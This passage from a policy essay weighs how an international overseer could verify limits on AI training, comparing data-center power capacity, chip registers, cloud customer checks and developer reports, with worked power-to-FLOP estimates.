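Arms control offers precedents for such lists. Parties to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty exchanged inventories of their large warships. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for strategic weapons under the 1991 START treaty. However, the purpose of a declared data center is less obvious than that of a warship or missile base, because the same facility could train a prohibited model or run email services.

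The usefulness of capacity data would depend on the limits that states choose. Four of the eight proposals prohibit training above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. With chips like those in Colossus 2, a 90-day run at one site needs about 160 MW of IT power at the highest limit and 0.16 MW at the lowest. A list of large sites would therefore be a reasonable starting point for enforcing the highest limit but almost useless for enforcing the lowest.

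Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips as the main method for international verification. A state could split a prohibited training run across 20 sites, each with 5,000 H100s and drawing only about 6 MW. A rule about data centers would also cover classified government facilities and many buildings without AI chips, whereas AI chips are the subject of the agreement and come from few factories. Scher and Thiergart also want states to monitor construction. They think tracking data centers may be sufficient for domestic rules, because companies are less determined to evade them than a hostile state would be.

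*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) treats public data, such as satellite images and open-source information, as a less robust supplement to six main ways of checking compliance: security features in chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors that measure power, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The methods that rely on staff could start soonest, while those that rely on chips and sensors need more research first.

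Two other proposals combine several sources. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the IAEA as its model and would use customer checks at cloud companies, data from tamper-resistant chips and audits of data centers, possibly with satellite and energy monitoring. Under *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the "custodians" of AI hardware would report the amount of computation to a national and an international agency. The international agency could lower the permitted amount as algorithms improve.

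### Does size still indicate risk?

Critics of compute-based oversight often object that smaller training runs can also be dangerous. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so compute thresholds are likely to fail to reduce risk. Better algorithms are one reason the relationship changes. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

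This affects capacity thresholds even more than FLOP thresholds, because chips also become more efficient. If compute per watt improves by 25 percent a year, the power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3.75 each year. A model that needs a 100 MW site today would need about 27 MW in one year, 7 MW in two and 2 MW in three. An agency could keep lowering the threshold, as *Keep the Future Human* suggests, but within two years the threshold would be below the size that satellites can reliably detect.

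Scher and colleagues want to slow this decline by restricting research on AI algorithms. They call the restriction controversial and would rather avoid it, but consider it necessary. Governments that reject it would have to accept that, over time, models with a given capability could be trained outside monitored sites.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. Scher and colleagues would prefer limits on capability but use compute because developers and inspectors can measure it in advance. Better algorithms also help developers with large clusters, so if these algorithms are widely available, the most capable models may still come from the largest sites, even as older capabilities come to need little compute. This reply works for an overseer that wants to know who is at the frontier, but not for one that wants to keep a particular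 dangerous capability out of everyone's reach.

Inference is a further problem because some models produce better answers when they use more compute on each question, so their abilities depend partly on how people run them after training. Scher and Thiergart also note that small models already run on a laptop. Capacity data can't show whether anyone is running a dangerous model on a small computer. The data can still limit estimates of how many copies of a large model a company could run at once, which matters if the danger comes from mass use.

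### Attacks, trade secrets and paperwork

A public register could help criminals or hostile states choose targets. It would add little risk for the largest AI sites, since Epoch AI already publishes most of their addresses. A complete list of mid-sized sites, with their chips and network connections, would be a more serious security risk. But the register doesn't have to be public. The START parties classified their agreement on site coordinates, and an AI overseer could publish regional totals while keeping site records confidential, though it would then have to protect a database that would be very attractive to attackers.

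Commercial secrecy is a weaker objection to reporting power figures than to reporting customer lists. Competitors can already estimate a large campus's capacity from its cooling equipment, but a list of customers and chips could reveal a developer's plans. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can expose sensitive information and concentrate power in whoever conducts it. They recommend limiting it to large-scale compute and using methods that check a claim without revealing the underlying data. The two-step form is similarly limited, because operators without large AI clusters would never have to name a customer.

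The form would take those operators little time. Even the 26,000 hours for a 1 MW threshold amount to about 15 full-time jobs worldwide. Operators might still ask why they should file, since Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data center power served purposes other than AI. Inspections take far more work than forms, so an overseer should first use chip sales and the short form to exclude sites without AI hardware.

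### Chip registers, customer checks and developer reports

Capacity data are an indirect measure of what an overseer wants to know. Three alternatives are more direct:

| Source | What it can show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity data | Location of large sites, upper limit on their compute | Chips, users and workloads |
| Chip register | Number, type, owner and location of chips | Smuggled and older chips, users |
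| Cloud customer checks | Who rents how much compute | Developers with their own chips, hidden clients |
| Developer reports | Training compute and purpose of a run | Runs that developers don't report |

With a chip register, an overseer can add up the chips' rated speeds instead of converting from megawatts. However, the register could leave out hardware sold before it starts or smuggled afterwards. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Chips could eventually help confirm their location by answering signals from several servers, since a fast answer shows that the chip is nearby. Scher and Thiergart expect this to take two to four years to develop and doubt that today's chips could protect the secret keys it needs.

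Customer checks are most useful for overseeing developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute. They would reveal little about Google, which trains on its own chips. Only developer reports directly give the training compute of a particular model, which the California, New York and EU thresholds use. To check a report without trusting the developer, an overseer could repeat small parts of the training run and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart think developing this method for use between states could take up to five years, because both sides would need a computing centre they trust.

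Power measurements can make these other records more reliable. At 35 percent utilisation, the 20,000 H100s declared at the example site could perform 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If verified customer records show that 30 percent of the chips' time went to inference, the remaining time could provide 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold. But the 48 MW reading is consistent with up to 7,600 undeclared H100s, which could raise the total to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

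If the operator installs a separate meter for the computing hardware and it never shows more than 30 MW, that leaves enough power for only about 700 undeclared H100s, and the limit falls to 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The overseer could then rule out a 10^26 FLOP run at the site in those 90 days, provided that inspectors have confirmed the type of chip and that utilisation was no higher than 35 percent. At 50 percent, the limit would be 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the operator would have to account for more of the chips' time.
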